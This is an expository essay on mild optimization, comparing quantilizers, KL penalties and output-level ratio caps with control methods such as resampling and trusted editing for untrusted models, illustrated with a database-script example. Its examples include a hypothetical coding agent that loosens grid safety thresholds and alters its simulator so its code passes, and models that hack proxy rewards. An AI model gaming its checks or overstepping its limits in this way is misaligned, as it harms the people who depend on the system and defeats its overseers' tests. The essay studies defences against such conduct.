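# Trusted editing and resampling as external substitutes for mild optimization

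## What mild optimization asks for, and what editing and resampling do

Mild optimization is the aim of building an AI system that does a task well enough and then stops, without searching through extreme solutions for a slightly higher score. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists it among eight open problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend. Trusted editing and resampling instead leave the model as it is, however hard it optimizes, and change which of its outputs are carried out.

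### Proxy scores and hidden costs

Both approaches start from the problem that any measure of success operators give an AI system, called the proxy score, leaves out part of what they care about. A hidden cost is harm that an action causes but the proxy score does not reflect. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presenting work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is the proxy score in this example, and the crash is the hidden cost.

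*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order the developers would. It reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimization then moves probability towards outputs that score high on the proxy but are worse by the true standard. A misspecified proxy therefore does damage only when the optimization is strong enough to find those outputs.

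*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true acceptability of the answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, based 60 per cent on true acceptability and 40 per cent on a spurious feature that is strongest in the rare answer. Random draws from the model average about 0.74 in acceptability. Always choosing the answer with the highest proxy score gives 0.4, the lowest of the three. Someone who checked the proxy against a sample of ordinary answers would probably have accepted it, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the rare one seldom appears.

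Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why bad solutions so often look extreme. If the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, which don't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

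Some current evidence suggests that language models behave this way without special prompting. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments for safety problems, into text tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Models did well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden objective from the start. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and prompts to explore more did not close it. The tasks are toys and the trained models are small, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem causes trouble in real use. But it is evidence against the hope that more training on the same proxy will fix the proxy's flaws.

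### One pink car

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains the idea in his wiki entry *Mild optimization* with the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops. A maximizer could fill the galaxies with pink cars, even with a modest goal. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further cars add nothing. It still cannot be certain of success, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car above a plan with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars slightly raises the probability, the maximizer picks that plan.

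Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry from a wiki that covered AI alignment, makes the same point with the broomstick from Disney's "Sorcerer's Apprentice". The cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's cameras could be faulty, so one more bucket always raises the expected score a little, and the workshop floods. Satisficing, which means accepting any option whose score passes a threshold, would let the broomstick stop at a plan with an expected score of 0.95, but it would also let it flood the workshop, since flooding passes the threshold too.

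Mildness concerns how hard a system optimizes any measure, including measures of safety, so it also differs from having little effect on the world. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds a house for its operator and is penalized for side effects. An operator who moves in will affect the local economy, which the penalty counts as impact, so the system can lower the penalty by keeping the operator out. Hard optimization turns a penalty meant as a safeguard into another flawed proxy.

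In 2016, Taylor and colleagues could not say how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because it was unclear how to measure optimization. They also remarked that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked resources and capability, which gives no reason to expect systems to stay mild as they improve.

Yudkowsky's entry nonetheless makes it fairly clear that mildness serves three purposes, and a substitute for mild optimization has to serve the same three.

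One aim of mild optimization is to put less pressure on flaws in the proxy score. A flaw does no harm if the search never reaches it, and a search that stops early reaches fewer flaws. Mild optimization also puts less pressure on the rest of the safety design. For example, an impact penalty with a subtle defect is more likely to keep working if the system isn't optimizing hard to drive that penalty to zero. Some pressure remains, so Yudkowsky still wants every other part to be as sound as its designers can make it.

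Mild optimization should also bound harm that nobody has listed. Taylor and colleagues point out that someone can give a house-building system a penalty for stripping materials from the neighbours' houses, but people cannot always anticipate which penalties are needed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more modern example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A utility company uses a very capable coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and rewards it for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could patch the reward against either change once they had seen it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

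Marklund and colleagues back this up with a theorem. It sets a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must carry before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. The limit rises as particular outcomes become harder to attain, because a designer who specifies one safe outcome needs others to fall back on when the environment rules that one out. For the coding agent, they imagine millions or billions of fallbacks, each perhaps terabytes long. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another, and a second version relaxes this only within groups of similar outcomes. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for a system that has learned a good deal about human preferences from text. But even without the theorem, the grid example shows why a bound on harm should not depend on someone having anticipated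 the harm.

Marklund and colleagues also observe that random or simple behaviour is safe in their setting, since getting a dangerous change accepted takes real competence. This suggests measuring an action against ordinary behaviour, as does the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions.

A mild optimizer also has to stay mild. If it stops early but builds a maximizer to finish the job, or rewrites itself into one, its mildness hasn't limited anything. Yudkowsky calls this requirement reflective stability and treats it as the key unsolved part of the problem.

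### Resampling, replacement and trusted editing

Trusted editing and resampling come from work on using models that may act against their operators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compares such models to untrusted insiders.

Trusted editing and resampling involve two models. The untrusted model is capable and may be working against its operators; μ(x) is the probability that it produces output x for a given request. The trusted model is usually weaker, and the operators believe it does not work against them; τ(x) is its probability of producing the same output. If τ is safe on average, it can serve as a reference distribution, a standard of ordinary behaviour for comparing other behaviour. A distribution over what a human would do could also serve as the reference. A monitor gives each output of the untrusted model a suspicion score, its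 estimate of how likely the output is to be harmful. Outputs that score below a threshold go through, and the procedures differ in what they do with the rest.

Resampling rejects a suspicious output from the untrusted model and draws another from the same model, so the final output is still the untrusted model's work. Replacement rejects the suspicious output and uses one from the trusted model. In trusted editing, the trusted model rewrites the suspicious output before it is used, so the result combines the untrusted model's work with the trusted model's corrections.

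Replacement has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes methods that swap an unsafe action for a safe one before it reaches the environment, as well as projection, which moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Projection loosely resembles trusted editing because both start from what the model proposed and change it. But the methods in the survey need a safety model that establishes which actions are safe. A trusted model that edits a script has no such guarantee to work from, and its reading of the script can be wrong.

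*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes a similar use of resampling, meant to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. The rule draws an output and accepts it only if the model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce it as each of a set of safe models, where the operator picks k. Otherwise it draws again. This ratio cap uses the models' probabilities and requires no judgment about whether the output looks harmful, whereas a suspicion threshold depends entirely on that judgment, so the two tests can disagree about the same output.

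### The maintenance scripts

Suppose a company has a model write database maintenance scripts, which typically delete expired records and tidy up what remains. The proxy score is highest for the fastest script that passes the company's tests. One in 100,000 of the trusted model's scripts does hidden damage, say by deleting records without first copying them to a backup. The tests don't check the backup, and skipping a step makes the script faster, so the damaging script gets the highest proxy score.

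If the company simply runs what the trusted model writes, the risk is small. Over 10,000 scripts, the chance that at least one does the damage is about 10 per cent. The risk grows if the company instead draws many scripts for each job and runs only the top-scoring one. With 1,000 draws, the chance that a given job runs the damaging script is about 1 per cent. With 100,000 draws it is 63 per cent, and with a million it is above 99.99 per cent. This increase comes entirely from the extra search, since the trusted model and the flaw in the proxy stay the same.

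The rate of one in 100,000 is for the trusted model, and the untrusted model's rate is unknown. A model that optimizes hard for speed might skip the backup nearly every time without any ill will, and a model that works against the company might do so deliberately.

Mild optimization has three jobs in this example. It puts less pressure on the proxy, so the chance of the damaging script stays near one in 100,000 even though that script scores best. It bounds unlisted harm, so the chance stays low even though nobody at the company thought about backups. Its mildness also has to last, which rules out a script that looks harmless tonight but installs a tuning program that keeps searching every night for faster scripts.

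If the monitor flags a script, resampling asks the untrusted model for another, which may contain the same shortcut. Replacement uses a script from the trusted model instead, which loses whatever the stronger model did better. Editing may restore the missing backup step, or it may tidy the script and still leave that step out.

The question is whether we can achieve the aim of mild optimization by limiting, from outside, how optimized an accepted action can be. With the quantilizer, MIRI put forward the view that a cap on selection is what makes optimization mild. A second, compatible view is that such a cap can come from outside. The rule of Vyas and colleagues lends this view support, since it works on the outputs of a finished model. Others disagree, holding that the search itself must be mild. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) supports their position by arguing that strong optimization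 favours strategies that resist outside restrictions.

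## The case for capping selection: satisficing and quantilization

### What a threshold lets through

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for how people and firms decide when they cannot work out the best option. They set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might fix a price in advance and accept the first offer that reaches it. For decision-makers with little time and information, this acts as a restraint, because they stop searching once they find something acceptable.

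But a satisficer's restraint comes mostly from how it searches and very little from its threshold, because the highest-scoring action meets the threshold whenever any action does. Suppose the company with the maintenance scripts accepts any script that passes its tests and finishes within an hour. Ordinary scripts take about 50 minutes, and the damaging script, which skips the backup, takes 10. A satisficer that tries ordinary scripts first will almost always stop at a harmless one, but a satisficer that builds the fastest script it can and then checks it against the limit will run the damaging one every time.

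The company could add a ceiling and reject any script that finishes in under 15 minutes. This would stop the damaging script, along with any harmless script that is just as fast, but it would accept the damaging script if it had a five-minute pause at the end. Hidden harm doesn't track the proxy score closely enough for a range of accepted scores to exclude it.

We can calculate the risk of one way of satisficing, in which the company draws scripts from the trusted model, whose distribution is τ, and runs the first that meets the limit. If half of the trusted model's scripts meet it, each of those scripts becomes twice as likely to be run, so the chance of the damaging script rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If the limit is so strict that only the damaging script meets it, the company will keep drawing until it gets that script. The risk therefore depends on the fraction of the reference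 distribution τ that meets the limit, which a score threshold does not control. A quantilizer fixes this fraction in advance and sets the threshold to match.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring actions that make up a fraction q of the reference distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent, measured by reference probability. With q = 1, it imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the reference might have taken.

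The formal definition, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes over from Jessica Taylor, only has to add a rule for the action at the cut-off. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a:

- for an action above the cut-off, Q(a) = τ(a)/q;
- for the action at the cut-off, Q(a) is whatever probability remains;
- for an action below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0.

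The first step in deriving Taylor's cost bound is to show that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, or Q(a) ≤ τ(a)/q for every a. The two sides are equal for actions above the cut-off, and Q(a) is zero for actions below it. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which cannot exceed τ(a)/q because the quantilizer would otherwise have had to go further down the ranking to fill its fraction.

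Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the reference's. According to MIRI's notice of Taylor's paper, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the reference, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

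The proof holds even if nobody knows what c is, so the same inequality covers skipped backups and damage that nobody has imagined. This is the protection against unlisted harm that mild optimization was supposed to offer. The proof does require c to be low on average under the reference. The chance of extreme behaviour is minuscule only if extreme actions are much rarer than q under the reference. This condition qualifies a popular account, *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, which calls the chance minuscule because the quantilizer picks from many mild actions and few extreme ones.

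In the running example, a maximizer always runs the damaging script because it scores highest. A satisficer may run it, with a probability that depends entirely on how it searches. A 0.01-quantilizer runs it with probability at most 0.00001/0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and reaches this limit exactly because the script ranks highest.

The bound also partly answers an old objection to satisficing, that building a maximizer is an excellent way to meet a threshold. MIRI points out that building a maximizer need not be a good way to quantilize. If one in a million of the trusted model's scripts installs a program that keeps searching for faster scripts, the 0.01-quantilizer runs such a script in at most one of every 10,000 jobs on average. But if the trusted model routinely installs such programs, the bound doesn't usefully limit how often the quantilizer does.

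### How much selection the bound buys

Selecting from the top fraction q gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer. Each further bit halves q and doubles the cost bound. One contributor to the online discussion *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore objects that quantilizing a generative model's output gains very little selection for a large increase in risk. A bigger model or longer training would probably add more capability than a few bits of selection.

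Quantilizers seem to be a way of making a weak model strong. To get more out of them, Taylor proposes what MIRI describes as "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the quantilizer must have low impact only within a restricted domain that the designer specifies. But even a plain quantilizer can be worth its risk when the top of the reference distribution is much better than the average and the hidden costs are rare enough.

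To see the trade-off, suppose that recovering the lost records would take 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes) of staff time, and that the company values staff time and running time equally, minute for minute. The hidden damage from the trusted model's scripts then averages 0.6 minutes per script. Suppose also that, compared with the model's typical script, the fastest 10 per cent save an average of 20 minutes, the fastest 1 per cent save an average of 30 minutes, and the damaging script saves 40 minutes.

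| Rule | Minutes saved | Expected hidden cost, in minutes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone (q = 1) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| Maximizer | 40 | 60,000 | −59,960 |

With these made-up figures, the 0.1-quantilizer does best. The 0.01-quantilizer saves 10 more minutes but raises the bound on expected loss by 54 minutes. This pattern is fairly general, because the bound grows in proportion to 1/q while the gain in proxy score usually levels off. If the proxy score were nearly flat across the reference distribution, plain imitation would do best, since selection would add risk and save almost no time.

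### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved two further results, which together make the quantilizer the best possible rule under her assumptions.

For any rule for choosing actions, let S(a) and τ(a) be the probabilities that the rule and the reference pick action a, and let r be the largest value of S(a)/τ(a). If we know only that the reference's average hidden cost is k, all of that cost might lie on the single action where this ratio is largest. That action would then cost k/τ(a), and the rule's expected cost would be S(a) · k/τ(a), which equals r · k. This is the rule's worst case, and being cautious about other actions doesn't lower it. If the rule ever picks an action that the reference never takes, its worst case has no limit, because we can't infer that action's cost from the reference's average.

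The other result is that a quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any rule that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. This cap limits the probability of each action a to τ(a)/q. A quantilizer gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to 1. Ties aside, any other rule has a lower average because it gives a lower-scoring action probability that a higher-scoring one could have had.

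So someone who knows only k and wants the best guaranteed value of score minus hidden cost can consider only quantilizers and choose q.

Comparing rules by their worst case makes sense when they select on a flawed proxy. In the worst case, hidden harms lie exactly where a rule has put its extra probability. This would be unlikely if the harms were unrelated to the proxy, but a rule that selects on the proxy puts its extra probability on high-scoring actions, and the actions whose scores overstate their value tend to be among those. The worst case is what actually happens in the script example.

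### Hidden benefits and the robust reward problem

Taylor's proof assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. Carey drops that assumption in a framework he calls the robust reward problem. It has four parts: a set of actions, an explicit reward U (the proxy score), a set of possible implicit rewards I that the designer has not written down, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as τ. True performance is U(a) + I(a). The agent doesn't know which I is the real one, so it tries to maximize its worst-case performance over all of them.

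Without some restriction on I, no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be "k-adequate", meaning that the average of I over the demonstrated actions is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will usually respect it when demonstrating the task.

When I has an upper limit b, the quantilizer still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. An action's shortfall, b − I, is never negative and averages at most b + k under the demonstrations, so by the earlier argument it averages at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. The expected loss from the implicit reward is therefore at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q, which reduces to Taylor's bound when b = 0.

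The second term can be large. Suppose many of the trusted model's slower scripts write a log that later saves an engineer up to one minute, and the company's tests don't count that saving. With q = 0.1, this possible benefit adds up to 9 minutes to the worst-case cost, which reduces the guaranteed net gain in the table from 14 minutes to 5. The quantilizer may drop the logs because they slow a script down, and their value may have hidden other costs in the trusted model's average.

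Quantilizing is the wrong choice in some other cases. Suppose I has a lower limit −L and no upper limit, so that hidden losses are modest and hidden benefits could be huge. Maximizing the proxy then guarantees at least the top score minus L, and imitating guarantees at least the average demonstrated score minus k. Carey shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. If the company ran every script on a spare copy of the database that it could restore in five minutes, it might as well run the fastest script and be guaranteed to save at least 35 minutes.

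If the implicit reward I is unbounded in both directions, only pure imitation has any performance guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrator and another less often. If I makes the first action terrible and the second wonderful, in amounts that cancel out in the demonstrations, it can make the strategy perform arbitrarily badly.

So the case for quantilizing depends on the proxy not missing large benefits, even if it misses disasters. This seems reasonable for a narrow job like database maintenance, since a script can destroy years of records but will rarely do much unrequested good. It is much harder to believe for an open-ended task with widespread effects, where both the hidden harm and the hidden benefit could be enormous. This may matter less than it seems, since the usual examples of mild optimization are limited tasks such as painting one car pink.

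### Why the cap has to hold for each action

Many training methods already keep a system close to some reference, usually by penalizing the average distance from it. Would an average limit work as well as a limit on every action?

Carey considers methods that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and closeness to the demonstrations. Suppose such a method takes the single action with the highest sum with certainty. The demonstrator might have been very unlikely to take that action, so the ratio between the two probabilities could be huge, even if the action looks typical. When the possible actions form a continuum, each exact action has probability zero under the demonstrations, and the method's performance has no lower limit.

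In practice, harm tends to depend on the kind of script rather than its exact characters, so the ratio that matters is the one for scripts that skip the backup. This weakens the objection when the chosen script is ordinary in every respect that matters. But the method still offers no protection when the chosen script skips the backup and otherwise looks ordinary, because a category with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has then become a certainty.

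The most common average limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference τ, this divergence is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions that π takes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's ratings, typically subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

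Because the divergence takes the logarithm of each probability ratio and then averages, it penalises rare, extreme actions only lightly. If τ produces the damaging script once in 100,000 draws and π produces it once in 100, the ratio is 1,000. Yet if π otherwise behaves like τ, the divergence is only about 0.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 nats, because it shifts probability across the whole ranking, but it runs the damaging script a tenth as often as π does.

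The table compares three limits on departure from τ, each set so that a 0.01-quantilizer just satisfies it. The right-hand column gives the highest probability each limit allows for the damaging script.

| Limit | Damaging script at most |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times likelier | 0.1% |
| Ratio averages at most 100 over the actions taken | about 3% |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | about 46% |

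The gap widens as the harm gets rarer. If the trusted model did the damage only once in a billion scripts, the limit on each action would cap its probability at 1 in 10 million, while the KL limit would still allow about 25 per cent. Making the trusted model safer therefore lowers the maximum risk proportionally under a limit on each action, but hardly at all under a KL limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for KL penalties. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. The result holds when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than the base model.

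A policy can add about m to its average reward by raising the probability of a reward above some very high level t to m/t, since a reward of at least t then occurs a fraction m/t of the time. The KL divergence is roughly m/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose. With a heavy tail, rewards above t were not very rare to begin with, so the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The policy can therefore make m arbitrarily large while behaving ordinarily except on very rare occasions.

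If the error is light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits how far the average reward can rise. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

These theorems show that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that training with a fixed penalty will more likely increase both reward and divergence. They are more worried about holding the divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of reward hacking and the severity of each hack. Once the reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further is to make the hacks more severe and offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of ordinary answers fall. They think true utility would then probably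 end up near the level of the base model.

A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, as they note. The policy that exactly maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(U(a)/β). If all rewards lie within a range of width R, no action can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With R/β = 4.6, this limit is about 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. A KL penalty can thus cap how much each action's probability increases, but only if the reward is bounded and training reaches the optimum.

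Kwa and colleagues examined two actual reward models, with roughly 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each and had the larger one score another 16,000 written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random sequences. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the theorem's policies, which gain a lot of reward with little divergence, were not available there. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about two fairly small models that are now old. Rewards from the outside world, such as profits, could well have heavier tails.

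The paper's last two theorems also give reason for caution about quantilizers. They replace the KL penalty with the condition that U exceeds a threshold, which, according to a footnote, could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. A quantilizer with a very small q behaves similarly. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings average true utility back to its starting level, since almost every action that passes does so because of error. Capping each action's probability relative to the base distribution still limits hidden harm in this situation, but it can't make selection on a bad proxy worthwhile.

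*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes changing the score itself. Best-of-N selection draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is open to reward hacking when the reward is accurate only for typical outputs, so the paper subtracts a penalty that is small for typical outputs and large for atypical ones. If the penalty always exceeds the error, the corrected reward never overstates an output's value. This guarantee is stronger than a quantilizer's, but it requires a way to detect every output on which the reward is wrong. An output that looks typical but does hidden damage gets a small penalty and keeps its high score.

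### Tests in games and grids

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Experiments with quantilizers are few and small.

The earliest comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The paper's "quantilising agent" visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. In the terms used here, it is a satisficer that chooses among acceptable states with equal probability, which makes it a quantilizer with a uniform reference distribution and a q that depends on the threshold.

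They prove a bound on how much reward this agent loses, assuming that good states are plentiful. Suppose at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. By assumption, at least 3.2 per cent of states have a true reward that high, so at most about 3.2 per cent of the acceptable states are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 (the uncorrupted share) × 0.968 (the threshold), or about 0.94. Ordinary reinforcement learners can lose nearly all the reward under the same conditions.

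The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps per run. The comparison agents were Q-learning, a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The table gives average true reward. The last column gives the calculated average for an agent that picks one of the corrupt or goal tiles with equal probability and stays there.

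| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent does about as well as the calculation predicts. With one goal tile it does worse, and its results differ across the three thresholds. In theory they should be the same, since all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, and the differences are too large to be chance over 100 runs. Individual runs also vary a great deal, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

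The poor results for softmax show that adding randomness is not enough. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over states ends up there half the time. The result depends heavily on what the agent randomizes over, and here the researchers chose a convenient option by hand.

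They also speculate about a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so a quantilizer that gave up 20 per cent of the score could probably have chosen among many winning strategies.

Carey came closer to the original proposal by using human demonstrations as the reference. He altered three standard test environments so that the agent received a misleading proxy:

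- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley. The true score counts the time taken and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a simulated leg has to move forward without falling. The proxy was how far it leaned forward, and there were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations, from a public collection.

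The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by proxy score, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learners trained on the proxy. In every environment, the reinforcement learner gamed the proxy and got a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q hardly improved on imitation. In the other two environments, quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation.

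This is nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the implicit reward has an upper limit, and so the only one where the quantilizer has a guarantee. Carey points out that his quantilizers saw only samples of the demonstrator's behaviour and only approximated the distribution they were meant to follow. This is a serious problem, since the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games leaves only about four games to learn from. The results are decent evidence that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it beats copying people.

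More recent experiments on related selection rules study best-of-N, which also caps selection. Best-of-N returns one of N draws, so it can return action a only if a is among them, which has probability at most N · τ(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer, however misleading the score is. Such a limit can still be too loose to prevent reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out assumptions under which such hacking is inevitable and characterizes the threshold at which it begins.

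*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a milder variant on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and, instead of always taking the top candidate, drew one at random with a preference for higher scores. They compared four strengths of this preference with always taking the top candidate, using 60 cases repeated ten times each. No single strength was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

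Softening the draw leaves the cap at 75, so the experiment is much better evidence about how to choose within a cap than about whether caps work. In best-of-N, the candidates also come from the model that operators are trying to steer, so the cap limits only what selection adds to that model's behaviour. It won't stop harmful behaviour that the model already produces often.

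## The case for imposing the cap from outside

An external cap can do a quantilizer's job only if it compares the untrusted model's distribution μ with the reference distribution τ, rather than taking the model's behaviour as given, as best-of-N does. The cap must also hold however the model produced its scripts.

Two papers on sampling contain rules that do this, though neither presents its rule as mild optimization. Vyas and colleagues wanted to keep a model from copying protected works. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, wanted to draw safely from a group of models when some may be malicious. Their rules are comparable to quantilizers because their theorems have the same form as Taylor's cost bound.

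### A ratio test on every output

Vyas and colleagues call their rule CP-k. With a single trusted model as the reference, it accepts an output y from the untrusted model if log₂(μ(y)/τ(y)) is at most k, and otherwise samples another output. The logarithm measures, in bits, how much more likely the untrusted model is to produce y than the trusted model is. With k = 3, an output passes if the untrusted model is at most eight times as likely to produce it. The operators can calculate both probabilities themselves, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the probability of a whole script is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

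To derive the guarantee, take a single draw. The chance that the rule draws y and accepts it is μ(y) if y passes the test and zero if it doesn't. Either way, this chance is at most 2ᵏ · τ(y). Now let ν be the acceptance rate, the probability that a draw from the untrusted model passes. The rule keeps drawing until something passes, so its overall probability P(y) of returning y is the single-draw chance divided by ν:

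P(y) ≤ (2ᵏ/ν) · τ(y).

The rule's expected hidden cost is then at most 2ᵏ/ν times the reference's, by the same step as in Taylor's proof. CP-k therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = ν/2ᵏ. The derivation uses no fact about the untrusted model except the acceptance rate, so μ could come from a maximizer or a random number generator.

Suppose the untrusted model skips the backup in 90 per cent of its scripts, while the trusted model does so once in 100,000. With k = 3, each damaging script that passes is at most eight times as likely as under the trusted model, so together they make up at most 8 in 100,000 draws. The test therefore rejects nearly all the damaging scripts, even though nobody at the company has thought about backups. If the harmless 10 per cent of scripts all pass, ν is about 0.1, and the company runs a damaging script in at most 80 of 100,000 jobs, compared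 with 90,000 without the test. The bound still holds if the untrusted model spreads the damage over a million slightly different scripts, because it limits their combined probability.

### What to do after a rejection

The weak point of the bound is the acceptance rate ν, which the company can measure but doesn't fully control. The bound weakens in proportion as ν falls. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median of the log ratio over the untrusted model's outputs. Half of the outputs then pass, so dividing by ν only doubles the cap.

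Suppose k = 3 is the median for the maintenance scripts. The cap is then 8 divided by ½, or 16, so the company runs the damaging script in at most 16 of 100,000 jobs, the same bound that a 1/16-quantilizer guarantees.

Suppose instead that the untrusted model writes the damaging script in 8 of 100,000 draws, and that this script barely passes the test while every other script fails. The company draws 12,500 scripts on average, throws away all but the last, and runs that one, which is always the damaging script. The bound still holds, since 2ᵏ/ν is now 100,000, but it guarantees nothing. A satisficer with too strict a limit fails in the same way.

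One remedy is to stop after R draws and abstain, which means returning no output because no candidate passed. Each draw adds at most 2ᵏ · τ(y) to the chance of returning y, so

P(y) ≤ R · 2ᵏ · τ(y),

whatever the acceptance rate is. With k = 3 and R = 4, the cap is 32. The company can therefore promise that the damaging script will run in at most 32 of 100,000 jobs without knowing anything about μ.

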